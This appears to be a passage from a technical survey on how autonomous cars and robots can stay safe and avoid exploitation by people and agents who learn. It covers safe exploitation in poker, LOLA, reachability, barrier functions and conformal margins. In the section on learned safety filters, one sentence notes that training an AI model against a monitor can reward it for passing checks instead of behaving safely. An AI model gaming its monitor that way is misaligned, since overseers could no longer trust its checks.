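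The restricted response to A60 has the highest average of all, but nearly all of its winnings came from A60. Protection against a wrong model doesn't make the model useful against other opponents. Against the other seven, the restricted response averaged about 7, compared with 51 for the near-equilibrium strategy.

Small errors in the model mattered much less. The programs S1239 and S1399 differ only in how long their designers ran the same calculation. The best response to S1399 won only 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239. The restricted responses won 105 and 111. This is encouraging for a forecaster whose rival has updated its software once since the training data was collected.

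None of the programs in this tournament learned during play, so the tournament tested robustness to a wrong model rather than to an opponent who studies the player. Johanson and colleagues also calculated exploitability in a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. An opponent in the full game can use distinctions that the simplified game ignores, just as a rival car can use anything the firm's simulator leaves out.

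### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response accepts some risk from the start. But Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found a way to exploit opponents without letting the expected payoff fall below the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini (2023) report in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured this was impossible.

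The method depends on gifts, which are actions that lower the opponent's expected payoff even when the player follows an equilibrium strategy. The player starts at equilibrium and keeps a running total, k, of the gifts so far. After each round, the player adds to k the expected payoff of its strategy against what the opponent did, minus the value of the game. Using the expected payoff keeps lucky wins out of the total. If the opponent holds hidden cards, the player counts only the gifts implied by the least favourable explanation of the opponent's actions. One version of the method waits until k is large enough to cover the possible loss from a full best response. Another always plays the most profitable k-safe strategy.

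Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, a fumble, which loses it 0.3 whatever the player does. One fumble raises k from 0 to 0.3. The player can then play rock 33% of the time, paper 63% and scissors 3%. This mix risks a loss of 0.3 for an expected gain of 0.15 under the rock-heavy forecast. If the opponent plays scissors next, k falls back to 0 and the player returns to random moves. If it plays rock, k rises to 0.9. An opponent that fumbles on purpose to set a trap can therefore win back no more than it lost by fumbling.

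Without the fumble, this player would never deviate. Random play earns 0 on average against every move, so it gains nothing from an opponent who plays rock half the time, even though that opponent is predictable. The method also needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for a large game. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the player starts with. A car firm could estimate that payoff, but the method would then guarantee only that exploitation doesn't make a weak controller's worst case any worse.

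*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for gifts by letting the player lose a small fixed amount over the whole match. The algorithm almost always plays the equilibrium strategy, and it doubles its share of exploratory play each time some alternative proves clearly better. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium uses every move, the expected loss never exceeds a constant. Against opponents who play badly and don't react, winnings eventually grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

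The algorithm can be slow to increase its exploration. In a match of 10,000 rounds, the formulas start the exploratory share at about 0.2%. Against the rock-heavy opponent, the algorithm would need about 7,000 rounds to double that share for the first time.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

All of these guarantees depend on how the player constructs its strategy. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) describe an agent that instead checks each finished strategy before using it. The agent starts at equilibrium and counts how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation. When an action's frequency clearly differs from its equilibrium rate, the agent updates its model with the smallest deviation that the evidence supports. It then computes restricted responses for increasing values of p. For each response, it calculates exactly how much a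 perfect opponent could win, and it never plays one for which that amount exceeds a preset budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce what the agent wins, but it can't raise the agent's expected loss above the budget.

They tested it in Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Over 800 hands against each of 24 flawed opponents, the agent won an average of 0.21 chips per hand, and the exploitability of its strategies never exceeded 0.15. A player that followed a best response half the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise won about the same, 0.23, but its exploitability reached 2.04. As with the rock-paper-scissors mixture, but on a larger scale, this player took on far more exploitability than it needed to for what it won.

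One test opponent played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a perfect response. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand over the match, compared with 1.25 for the same agent without the budget.

Safety made the agent slow to exploit subtle errors. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of the correct 10% requires about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provided only tens of observations for each kind of situation. Among 12 opponents with small errors spread throughout their play, the agent began to exploit only one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000.

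The check took about 3 milliseconds because Leduc has only 288 decision situations. Nobody can list every way a street encounter might unfold, so a car company would have to approximate the perfect opponent with a search or a trained adversary, and would lose the exact guarantee.

### Why a collision is different from a lost hand

Restricted Nash response and safe exploitation were both developed for zero-sum games, where one side's loss is the other's gain. In a collision on the street, both sides lose, so an opponent that does what is best for itself will rarely do the most harm it can to the car.

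Damer and Gini illustrate the difference with a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which some pairs of moves give both players a bonus and others penalise both. If the player forecasts rock, its best reply earns 1.5 when the forecast is right. An opponent who best responds to that reply leaves the player with −0.5, while one who wants to hurt the player leaves it with −1.5. Their method controls these two risks separately. It assumes that the opponent follows the forecast with probability w and otherwise maximises its own payoff, and it limits how far the player's worst possible payoff may fall below what the player could have guaranteed. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the restricted Nash idea to games with several opponents, each with its own probability of following a forecast.

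Damer and Gini also point out a case in which a limit on risk has no effect. If the opponent has a move that hurts the player equally whatever the player does, every strategy has the same worst case, so every strategy passes. A driver determined to ram the car is such an opponent. If no controller can rule out a crash, a limit based on the worst payoff permits reckless driving as well as careful driving.

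Another problem with the account of gifts is that it measures saved time and injuries in the same unit. Suppose a designer counts a collision as equal to 10,000 seconds of delay. If a driver's mistakes have saved the car 10 seconds, the car may then take an extra 0.1% chance of a collision. The person hit might be someone else, who had not saved the car any time.

Using an average also assumes that play continues. A poker player who loses a hand can play the next one. Sørensen, in *Repeated zero-sum games with budget*, studies games that repeat until one player runs out of money, and notes that the best strategy can depend on how much has been won or lost so far. A fatal collision ends the game for somebody, and later gains don't make up for it. These methods are therefore better suited to deciding how much delay a car should risk to get through traffic. The limit on collisions should be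 a separate constraint that is never relaxed to save time.

### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

Safe exploitation treats the opponent's next strategy as a threat, while opponent shaping tries to influence what the opponent will learn. Foerster and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known shaping method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

An ordinary learner adjusts its policy x in the direction that most improves its payoff V₁(x, y), treating the other agent's policy y as fixed. A LOLA learner expects the other agent to take a learning step as well:

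Δy = α × ∂V₂/∂y

Here V₂ is the other agent's payoff and α is the size of its step. Because V₂ depends on x, changing x also changes what the other agent learns. LOLA therefore adds a term to the usual gradient:

∂V₁/∂x + (∂V₁/∂y) × (∂Δy/∂x)

The extra term multiplies the effect of y on the learner's payoff by the effect of x on the other agent's next step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners usually end up betraying each other, Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA learners mostly learned to cooperate and to retaliate when betrayed.

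The method can also go wrong. Letcher and colleagues (2019) gave an example that could describe two cars from different firms merging into one lane. Let x and y, between 0 and 1, be how assertively each car drives. The first car's loss is (x + y)² − 2x, where the squared term is the trouble they cause by pushing in together and 2x is the time it saves by being assertive. The second car's loss is (x + y)² − 2y. If both start equally assertive and α is 0.1, they end up as follows:

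| Learners | Final assertiveness | Loss to each |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| LOLA against an ordinary learner | 1 and 0 | −1 and 1 |
| Two LOLA learners | 0.625 and 0.625 | 0.31 and 0.31 |
| Best joint choice | 0.25 and 0.25 | −0.25 and −0.25 |

A LOLA learner pushes harder because it predicts that the other car will learn to back off. This works against an ordinary learner, but when both cars use LOLA, neither backs off, and both do worse than if neither had anticipated the other's learning. Letcher and colleagues proposed a corrected version that reduces the shaping term where it would pull the learners away from a stable solution.

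LOLA doesn't require a zero-sum game, but it needs a model of the other agent's payoff and of how that agent learns. Later methods relax parts of this requirement. Lu and colleagues (2022) treat each complete game as one move in a longer game, and learn by trial and error which policies lead opponents to adapt favourably. Their method doesn't need a formula for the opponent's learning, but it takes far more practice than a firm could get on a street. Kim and colleagues (2022) look beyond the next learning step to the behaviour the other agents eventually settle into. Sagheb and colleagues note that game-based methods of influence generally assume the robot knows a person's payoffs or can estimate them in advance.

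### Predicting the other's prediction

The two LOLA cars fail because each models the other as a simpler learner than itself. The same failure can happen without learning, whenever each agent's action depends on its prediction of what the other predicts. McCracken and Bowling observe that a perfect model of another perfect modeller would need an infinite chain of nested models.

Real agents reason about each other for only a limited number of steps, which economists call their level of reasoning. At a narrow crossing, a level-0 agent goes without predicting what the other agent will do. A level-1 agent expects the other to go, so it waits. A level-2 agent expects the other to wait, so it goes.

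If a level-2 car meets a level-1 pedestrian, the car goes and the pedestrian waits. Two level-1 agents both wait. Two level-2 agents both go, and so do a level-2 car and a level-0 pedestrian, such as a child who hasn't noticed the car. In that last case, the car wrongly expects the pedestrian to wait, as an attentive person would. More reasoning doesn't help the car unless it is also right about the other agent's level.

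Simple learners are easy to exploit for the same reason. Fictitious play, for example, counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to the totals. If the opponent has played mostly rock, it plays paper. An opponent who knows this can keep the same count, predict each move and beat it round after round, because the method doesn't account for opponents that predict it.

One remedy is to prepare for several kinds of opponent at once. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues) replaces the single forecast with a set of possible strategies that contains the true one with high probability. At the crossing, the car would keep both the attentive and the inattentive pedestrian in its set until it had evidence of which one it faced. Traffic rules also remove some of the guessing. A driver at a red light doesn't need to know what the other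 driver expects, as long as both obey the light.

### Robots that adapt along with their partners

A robot can also learn from experience how its partner changes, without modeling the partner's reasoning. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) describes a robot arm that gets a reward when the tower it builds matches a person's. Some people copy the robot's last choice of block, some avoid it, and others ignore the robot.

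Their method, RILI, assumes that the person has a strategy z that stays fixed during one interaction and then changes:

next z = f(current z, what happened in the interaction)

The robot observes neither z nor the rule f. From its own recent states, actions and rewards, it learns a compact representation of both, called latent because nobody labels it. It then chooses actions for both the current reward and their effect on the person's future strategy. For example, if people tend to copy it, the robot learns to start with blocks it can easily reach again. Two earlier methods, LILI and SILI, also learned latent strategies but assumed everyone changes by the same rule. RILI allows the rule to differ between people and to change over time.

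Parekh and Losey tested the method with people in two tasks. The robot learned a game of tag from scratch. For tower-building, it first trained with simulated partners and then had 30 interactions with each person. The method earned higher rewards than the earlier ones in both tasks. Parekh and Losey also derived a lower bound on the robot's expected reward with new people. The bound holds only if the new people come from the same distribution as those the robot has already interacted with, so it doesn't cover someone who has studied the robot and adopts a new rule to defeat it. The bound is also little help in predicting rare accidents, because it applies to average reward.

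Berducci, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Adaptive Safety for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply learning to the safety controller itself. Their robot measures its distance from danger with a number h, which must stay at or above zero. At each time step, a filter adjusts the robot's action so that

next h ≥ (1 − γ) × current h

When h is 10, the robot may reduce it to 9 in one step if γ = 0.1, or to 5 if γ = 0.5. A low γ can make the robot so cautious that it never reaches its goal, and the best setting depends on how many other robots there are and how they behave. Berducci and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose γ from the last five observations, in simulations with varied traffic and racing opponents. The network earned high rewards while keeping collisions close to the permitted rate.

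The other agents in these simulations reacted to the robot but didn't learn from it. An opponent that did learn might discover which behaviour loosens the filter, keep it up until the robot came close, and then change. Training an AI model against a monitor carries a related risk, since it can reward the model for passing the monitor's checks instead of behaving safely. The filter's formula doesn't remove the danger, because it predicts the next h by assuming that other agents keep a constant velocity. If one of them turns, h can fall below zero even if γ was well chosen. A firm whose controller learns how cautious to be should therefore set a minimum level of caution that no observed behaviour can lower.

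## Guarantees that hold whatever others do, and their cost

A worst-case guarantee covers every behaviour in a stated set, whatever its cause. If the set contains everything a pedestrian can physically do, the guarantee holds whether or not the pedestrian has learned how the car behaves. The designer doesn't have to measure how pedestrians respond to the car or wait for their behaviour to settle, but the car has to be ready for things that people almost never do.

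### Reachability analysis as a two-player game

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. Any state that puts them closer than that is a failure. The analysis works backwards from the failures to find every earlier state from which the second aircraft could force a failure, however well the first aircraft flew. The first aircraft is safe as long as it stays out of this larger region.

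In discrete time steps, the calculation solves

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over o of V(next state) }

Here g(x) is the distance to spare in state x and is negative in a failure, u is the ego agent's action, and o is the other agent's action. V(x) is the smallest distance to spare over the rest of the encounter when the ego agent acts to maximize that distance and the other agent acts to minimize it. States where V(x) is zero or more are safe.

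In the analysis, the other agent chooses o after seeing u. Bansal and colleagues describe this as an informational advantage at every instant, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) points out that it makes the result conservative. It also means the guarantee still holds if an opponent learns the car's entire program, because the analysis already accounts for any advantage that knowledge could give.

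Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s can brake at 5 m/s² and can't steer. It stops in 2 seconds, after 10 metres. If a person straight ahead can walk towards it at 2 m/s, the two together cover 14 metres in that time, so from anywhere nearer than 14 metres the person can force a collision with a moving car. If the person can ride towards it at 8 m/s, the distance is 26 metres. (Nothing stops someone from walking into a car that is standing still.)

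So the guarantee depends on the limit that the designer assumes for the other agent's movements. It still holds if people change their habits within that limit, but not if they start using vehicles that can exceed it. For example, a car certified for people on foot loses its guarantee when scooters arrive in the district.

The other difficulty is computing V. The standard method uses a grid, whose number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, a car described by five variables and a person described by two need 100 trillion points. For larger problems, engineers train a neural network to approximate V, but the guarantee doesn't automatically hold for the approximation.

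### Control barrier functions

The filter that Berducci and colleagues tuned, described earlier, uses a control barrier function, a measure h of the distance from danger that may fall only at a limited rate. In continuous time, the rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, and at zero it must not fall at all. The filter replaces the planner's proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies this rule.

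Let h be the gap between the car and the person, and first suppose the person stands still. With α = 0.5 per second, the car may close at most half the current gap per second, so it can drive at 10 m/s when the gap is 20 metres and at 5 m/s when it is 10 metres. If the car is driving at the 10 m/s limit, it must at first brake at 5 m/s², its maximum, to stay within the limit as the gap shrinks.

If the person walks towards the car at 2 m/s, the gap closes at 12 m/s instead of 10, and following the same rule takes 6 m/s² of braking, which is more than the car can do. To allow for the walker, the designer has to lower α to 5/12. The car then needs a gap of at least 12 ÷ (5/12) = 28.8 metres to drive at 10 m/s.

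| Other's top speed towards the car | Gap needed at 10 m/s, by reachability | Gap needed at 10 m/s, by this barrier rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 10 m | 20 m |
| 2 m/s | 14 m | 29 m |
| 8 m/s | 26 m | 65 m |

The barrier rule needs more room because it slows the car gradually, while the reachability calculation lets the car wait and then brake as hard as it can. The barrier rule also takes much less computation. But both need a limit on what the other agent can do. If a designer replaces that limit with a prediction, such as constant velocity, the guarantee again depends on a forecast. Berducci and colleagues acknowledge that limited information about the other agents rules out full safety guarantees.

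A proposed barrier function may also be invalid. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested several standard designs on one simulated vehicle on a race track, with no other agents. Three classical barrier designs kept the vehicle safe in 68, 73 and 86 of 100 runs, while the numerical reachability solution kept it safe in all 100. The worst design accounted for the edge of the track but not for the vehicle's speed limits, and it labelled about a quarter of unsafe states as safe.

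### Rules that assume reasonable conduct

Traffic would barely move if every car prepared for everything that others could physically do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-Driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that assume others will behave within reasonable limits. The best-known rule sets the distance to the car in front:

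distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

The following car drives at v and the leading car at w. The following car may accelerate at a for its reaction time ρ before it starts braking at b or harder. The rule assumes that the leading car never brakes harder than B.

At 20 m/s for both cars, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the distance is about 40 metres. If the leading car could stop instantly, it would be 65 metres, so the assumption about reasonable braking shortens the distance by 25 metres.

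The rules guarantee that a car which follows them will never cause a collision, and that there will be no collisions if everyone follows them. Neither guarantee covers a driver who cuts in 15 metres ahead and brakes hard. Under the rules, that driver is to blame, but the passengers in both cars may still be hurt.

Drivers who learn the rule also learn that these cars always keep a 40-metre gap in front and will fall back rather than contest it. Under another of the rules, right of way is given, not taken, so the car must give way to someone who ignores its priority. Each cut-in at 15 metres makes the car drop back another 25 metres, which delays it by 1.25 seconds at this speed. The delay is small for one passenger, but the traffic behind has to slow down too.

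In reciprocal collision avoidance, robots share the work of avoiding a collision. In the best-known version, by van den Berg and colleagues (2011), each of two robots calculates the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time, and makes half of that change. If both do this, they pass safely without communicating.

Suppose the required change is 0.4 m/s, so each robot should contribute 0.2 m/s, but only one does. At the next step, 0.2 m/s is still missing, and that robot contributes 0.1 m/s, then 0.05 m/s, and so on. It ends up making almost all of the change, and later than it should, while the required change grows as the two get closer. If it still avoids the collision, the other agent has not had to change course. An agent that learns from experience will therefore learn to do nothing, which makes the assumption behind the proof false.

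### Margins that widen when the forecast starts to fail

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac et al., 2018) lets the robot adjust its caution during the encounter. A parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the action that scores highest in the robot's model of them. As β falls, the forecast spreads from a few paths to nearly everything the person could do, and the robot keeps clear of a much larger area. The robot updates its estimate of β after every observation.

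Suppose a person has two actions to choose from. They pick the expected one 95% of the time if β is 3, and about 52% of the time if β is near 0.1. A robot that starts by giving both values of β equal probability becomes 91% sure that its model is unreliable after one unexpected action.

This works well when the forecast fails for an innocent reason, such as a puddle that the person can see and the robot can't. But someone who knows the method can exploit it by behaving predictably at first. If the robot has become 99% sure of its model, one unexpected action lowers that only to 91%, and a second lowers it to about 50%. The margin is therefore narrowest just after a long run of predictable behaviour. A person can also make the robot back away by moving erratically.

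*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes this kind of deception in the safety analysis. In its simulation, a car meets someone who may be a pedestrian, moving at up to 2 m/s in the relevant direction, or a Segway rider, moving at up to 8 m/s. When the car gives one type a probability below 20%, it stops preparing for the movements that only that type could make. In the braking example, ruling out the rider would cut the distance from 26 metres to 14.

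The analysis is again a two-player game, but the state now includes the car's beliefs as well as everyone's positions. The other agent can act ambiguously to keep the car uncertain, and the car can plan for how quickly it would notice a change. In one simulated encounter, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements to hide which they were. The car turned left, which led the person to reveal that they were on foot, and then passed safely on the right.

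The guarantee rests on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis: nobody does anything that the car has already ruled out. They simulated 1,000 encounters with each of several kinds of person and compared their policy with a fully robust one that never ruled anything out. A failure was a collision or leaving the road, and the unfinished trials include the failures:

| Simulated person | Game-based policy: failed | Game-based policy: unfinished | Fully robust policy: failed | Fully robust policy: unfinished |
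|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary who obeys the hypothesis | 5.7% | 5.9% | 22.3% | 84.6% |
| Adversary who breaks it | 36.4% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 84.4% |
| Ordinary person with some randomness | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 54.5% |

The robust policy should never have failed, but it did because both policies were neural-network approximations. In a version of the problem small enough to solve numerically on a grid, the robust policy had no failures against either kind of opponent and took 6.3 seconds on average. The game-based policy took 4.7 seconds, with no failures when the hypothesis held and a 3.3% failure rate when it didn't.

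A later paper, *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026), measured how much safety depends on the hypothesis. In 475 of 20,000 simulated encounters with a deceptive opponent, the car ruled out what the opponent went on to do. Of those 475 encounters, 338 (71%) ended in failure, compared with 0.5% of the rest. Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognise starting situations in which the inference is likely to fail, and had the car refuse them or hand over to a more cautious filter. This raised the certified safety level from 97.3% to 99.2%.

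However, that certificate is statistical and comes from test runs against one fixed opponent. It also assumes that the filter doesn't change how people behave. Hu reasonably argues that less aggressive opponents will usually be less dangerous than the one in the tests, but an opponent who keeps learning may become more dangerous.

### Correcting the margin after every miss

Adaptive conformal methods make no assumption about why people behave as they do. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the idea in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, where they adjusted the target failure rate after each error. A simpler version adjusts the margin q directly:

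next q = q + η(miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and η sets the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5 metres, each miss widens the margin by 45 centimetres and each success narrows it by 5 centimetres. The margin can stay the same on average only if nine successes occur for every miss.

Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, give a short proof that this controls the long-run miss rate. Adding up all the updates over T steps shows that

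average miss rate = α + (final q − first q)/(ηT)

If no error can exceed B, the margin can't grow much beyond B, because misses stop once it gets there. It can't fall much below zero either, because every step is then a miss, which raises it again. The average miss rate over T steps is therefore at most α + (B + η)/(ηT). With α at 10%, B at 5 metres and η at 0.5, that is 11.1% over 1,000 steps. The bound holds for any sequence of errors up to B, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the rule and the car's plans.

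An average miss rate of 10% over 1,000 steps allows 100 misses in a row. Suppose η is 0.05 metres and the margin starts at 4.5 metres. A pedestrian behaves exactly as forecast for 900 steps, and the margin shrinks by half a centimetre per step until it reaches zero. The pedestrian then moves unexpectedly for 100 steps, and every one is a miss. These misses widen the margin back to 4.5 metres, and the overall miss rate is exactly 10%. At ten steps per second, those 100 misses leave the car without a valid margin for ten seconds, which is longer than most crossings take.

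A larger step lowers the limit on consecutive misses, to 12 when η is 0.5 metres. But the margin also shrinks ten times as much after each success, and the long-run miss rate stays the same. Misses are unavoidable under this rule, because the margin keeps shrinking until one occurs. That is tolerable if a miss means that a person was slightly outside the predicted region, but not if it means a collision.

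Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues presented in 2024, applies the same kind of update to the controller's caution instead of to a margin. It works with any loss the designer chooses, such as getting too close to someone. The guarantee requires the controller to be "eventually safe", meaning that if it stays cautious enough for long enough, the average loss falls below the target whatever others do. This reintroduces an assumption about the other agents, because if a driver can keep getting too close to a car that has already nearly stopped, no setting is cautious enough and the bound doesn't apply.

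Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, combine this theory with barrier functions for robots that can't communicate. Each robot forecasts how the others will move and uses the forecast in its barrier rule, with an extra term λ:

predicted rate of change of h + α(predicted h) + λ ≥ 0

In this formula, α is a function that increases with h. A negative λ makes the rule stricter. At regular intervals, the robot compares the forecasts with what the others really did and updates λ:

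next λ = λ + η(ε − loss)

The loss measures how much looser the rule was than it would have been with perfect forecasts, at the worst moment and for the worst neighbour in the interval. It lies between −½ and ½, and its target is ε. When the loss exceeds ε, λ falls. Huriot and Sibai prove that the average loss approaches ε or less for any sequence of movements, provided the forecast errors are bounded and the robot can always find an action that satisfies the rule.

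They state that this doesn't guarantee collision avoidance. They tested the method by adding a virtual robot to drone footage of pedestrians on the Stanford campus. In one scene, the robot without the update spent 14 video frames in collision and reached its goal in 13.9 seconds. With the update and a target of −0.4 or −0.2, it had no collisions but took 19.2 seconds. With a target of 0.4, it spent 18 frames in collision, more than without the update. Even a robot with perfect forecasts spent 13 frames in collision, because it didn't follow its commanded speed exactly.

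The pedestrians were recordings, so they couldn't react to the robot or learn from it. If they had, the theorem would still hold, but the collision counts might have been different.

### What caution costs

In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' simulated crossing, the car's presence could push the pedestrian off course at up to 1 unit per second, and a run lasted 5 seconds. A margin that covers every possible push therefore has to be 5 units wide, plus any allowance for random movement. The margin they learned from data settled near 0.78 units, less than a sixth as wide.

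Some of the difference comes from ignoring the designer's knowledge that the push weakens with distance. The push reaches 1 unit per second only when the car is touching the pedestrian. At the minimum permitted distance of 0.8 units it is about 0.61, so a car that always keeps at least that distance can push the pedestrian by at most about 3 units. The rest comes from accepting a 10% miss rate and assuming that future pedestrians will react as current ones do.

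In a crowd, planning for the worst case may leave the robot nowhere to go. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. If people stand 3 metres apart and each can move at 1.5 m/s in any direction, any two neighbours could close the gap between them within one second. A robot that avoids everywhere they might be has no clear path beyond that second, so it stops or makes pointless detours, even though people are walking through the same crowd without trouble.

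Trautman and Krause argued that a dense enough crowd leaves no free path even when every forecast is exact, so better forecasts of each person don't solve the problem. People get through because others make room for them. Trautman and Krause therefore predicted the robot and the people jointly, so that the robot expects people to cooperate in avoiding collisions.

This gets the robot moving by giving up the worst-case guarantee. The robot now depends on a forecast of how people respond to it, which can go out of date. For example, if people learn that the robot always stops when they don't make room, some will stop making room.

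Switching between a fast policy and a cautious one can recover some of the lost speed. Huang and colleagues did this in a highway simulation, using the adaptive margin to decide when to be cautious. When they raised the car's top speed beyond what it had trained for, the fast policy drove at 35 m/s, but its runs lasted an average of 19 seconds out of 40 and usually ended in a collision. The switching car lasted 38 seconds but averaged only 24 m/s.

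### Proof against collision but not against exploitation

In the braking example, a car with a perfect reachability filter will never hit the walker while the car is moving. A walker who knows this can set off towards the car from just over 14 metres away and be certain that it will stop.

Extra caution makes it easier to force a stop. A car that also allows for riders has to start braking at 26 metres, so a pedestrian can stop it from almost twice as far away. If the car then accelerates at 2 m/s², each forced stop from 10 m/s delays it by 3.5 seconds, plus however long the pedestrian stands there. The safe strategies from game theory described earlier can limit these delays only if the car has some choice about when to yield, which it doesn't have at the edge of the safe region.

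*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) considers zero-sum contests between two robots with perfect safety filters. The robots learn to compete with the filters on, so each one's strategy accounts for when its filter will step in. The paper shows that if they reach an equilibrium, neither can exploit the other with any safe policy.

The result holds only if the opponent also cares about safety. Two fleets with good filters might meet that condition when their cars compete for a gap in traffic. A driver willing to risk a crash doesn't meet it, and neither does a pedestrian who leaves all precautions to the car.

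## Testing the controller against agents that learn

Every guarantee described so far depends on an assumption about the other agents, such as a top speed or a limit on how strongly they react. Testing can show that an assumption is false before anyone gets hurt. A firm should start with replayed recordings, which are cheap and catch simple faults, and then gradually give the other agents more freedom to respond.

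### Replaying recorded traffic

In a replay test, the controller drives a simulated car through a recorded scene while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The non-reactive mode of nuPlan, a widely used benchmark for driving software, works this way (*Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling*, 2025).

Replaying recorded traffic exposes software faults and poor forecasts of familiar behaviour, and engineers can rerun the same scenes after every update. But the people in a recording cannot respond to the new controller, so a replay can show collisions that would not happen on the road and miss ones that would. If the car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded driver behind carries on and hits it, though a real driver might have avoided the collision. A pedestrian who would have taken the early braking as an invitation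 to cross stays on the kerb.

### Traffic that reacts

In nuPlan's reactive mode, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the surrounding vehicles. It sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the most relevant of these vehicles with a model trained on recorded human driving. On nuPlan's hard scenarios, this reversed the order of the leading planners (scores are out of 100):

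| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid (mostly rules) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| The human driver's recorded route | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The last row suggests that the IDM traffic was the problem, since a route driven by a person scored worse in it than two simple planners. The learned traffic may also be biased, because both it and the planners that gained from it imitate human driving. On ordinary scenarios, PDM-Closed scored higher than both learned planners with either kind of traffic.

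Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested a planner trained by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive among each other and learn by trial and error. The planner caused almost no collisions among its own copies, but its collision rate among IDM vehicles was about ten times as high and did not improve steadily over 100 billion steps of training. On 1,000 highly interactive scenes, it scored 59.5 with self-play traffic, 46.7 with IDM traffic and 38.8 with replayed traffic. Because the planner had learned the habits of its training partners, a firm should test its controller with agents that were not used in training and that are less accommodating than the collision-averse drones in the study described earlier.

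Distelzweig and colleagues also built aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. When the cautious one drove the test car, it collided slightly more often than the normal one. The researchers attribute this to hesitation in dense traffic. But pedestrians and cyclists in their benchmark repeat their recorded movements, so it can't test how they respond to a car.

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores the realism of simulated traffic based on how probable the simulation makes the movements that people actually made, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains. On the 2025 version, vehicles that simply hold their velocity score 0.40, according to *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), and a leading model, SMART-R1, scores 0.79. A high score doesn't imply careful driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human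 data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than self-play policies that scored about 0.725.

A perfect score wouldn't show how the controller performs once people adapt to it either. Each scene lasts 9.1 seconds (*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2025), which leaves no time to learn, and the recordings show people around whichever cars were on the road that day. To test learning, engineers have to give simulated people a memory and have the same people meet the car hundreds of times. For example, after each encounter, each person could update their estimate of how likely the car is to stop. Since nobody knows exactly how real people learn, the firm should try several learning rules, including fast learning, slow learning and copying neighbours. These tests can show which kinds of learning would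 break the guarantee, but engineers would have to observe real encounters to find out which kinds occur.

### Searching for likely failures

Ordinary simulation wastes most of its time on encounters in which nothing goes wrong. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents a general framework that uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely path to a failure. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who either lunges once, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or hesitates three times in a row, with a probability of 1 in 10 each time. Three hesitations have a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the search should settle on them.

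The method doesn't need access to the controller's internals. Lee also describes a version that finds failures which occur in one system but not in another, so a firm can look for encounters that its updated controller handles worse than the old one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method from aircraft collision avoidance to cars. In that study, deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those an older search method found, and did so more efficiently.

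The search tends to find failures that no controller could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reduced both problems by building knowledge about driving into the search. A firm with a reachability analysis could also discard any failure that starts in a state where no controller could have guaranteed safety.

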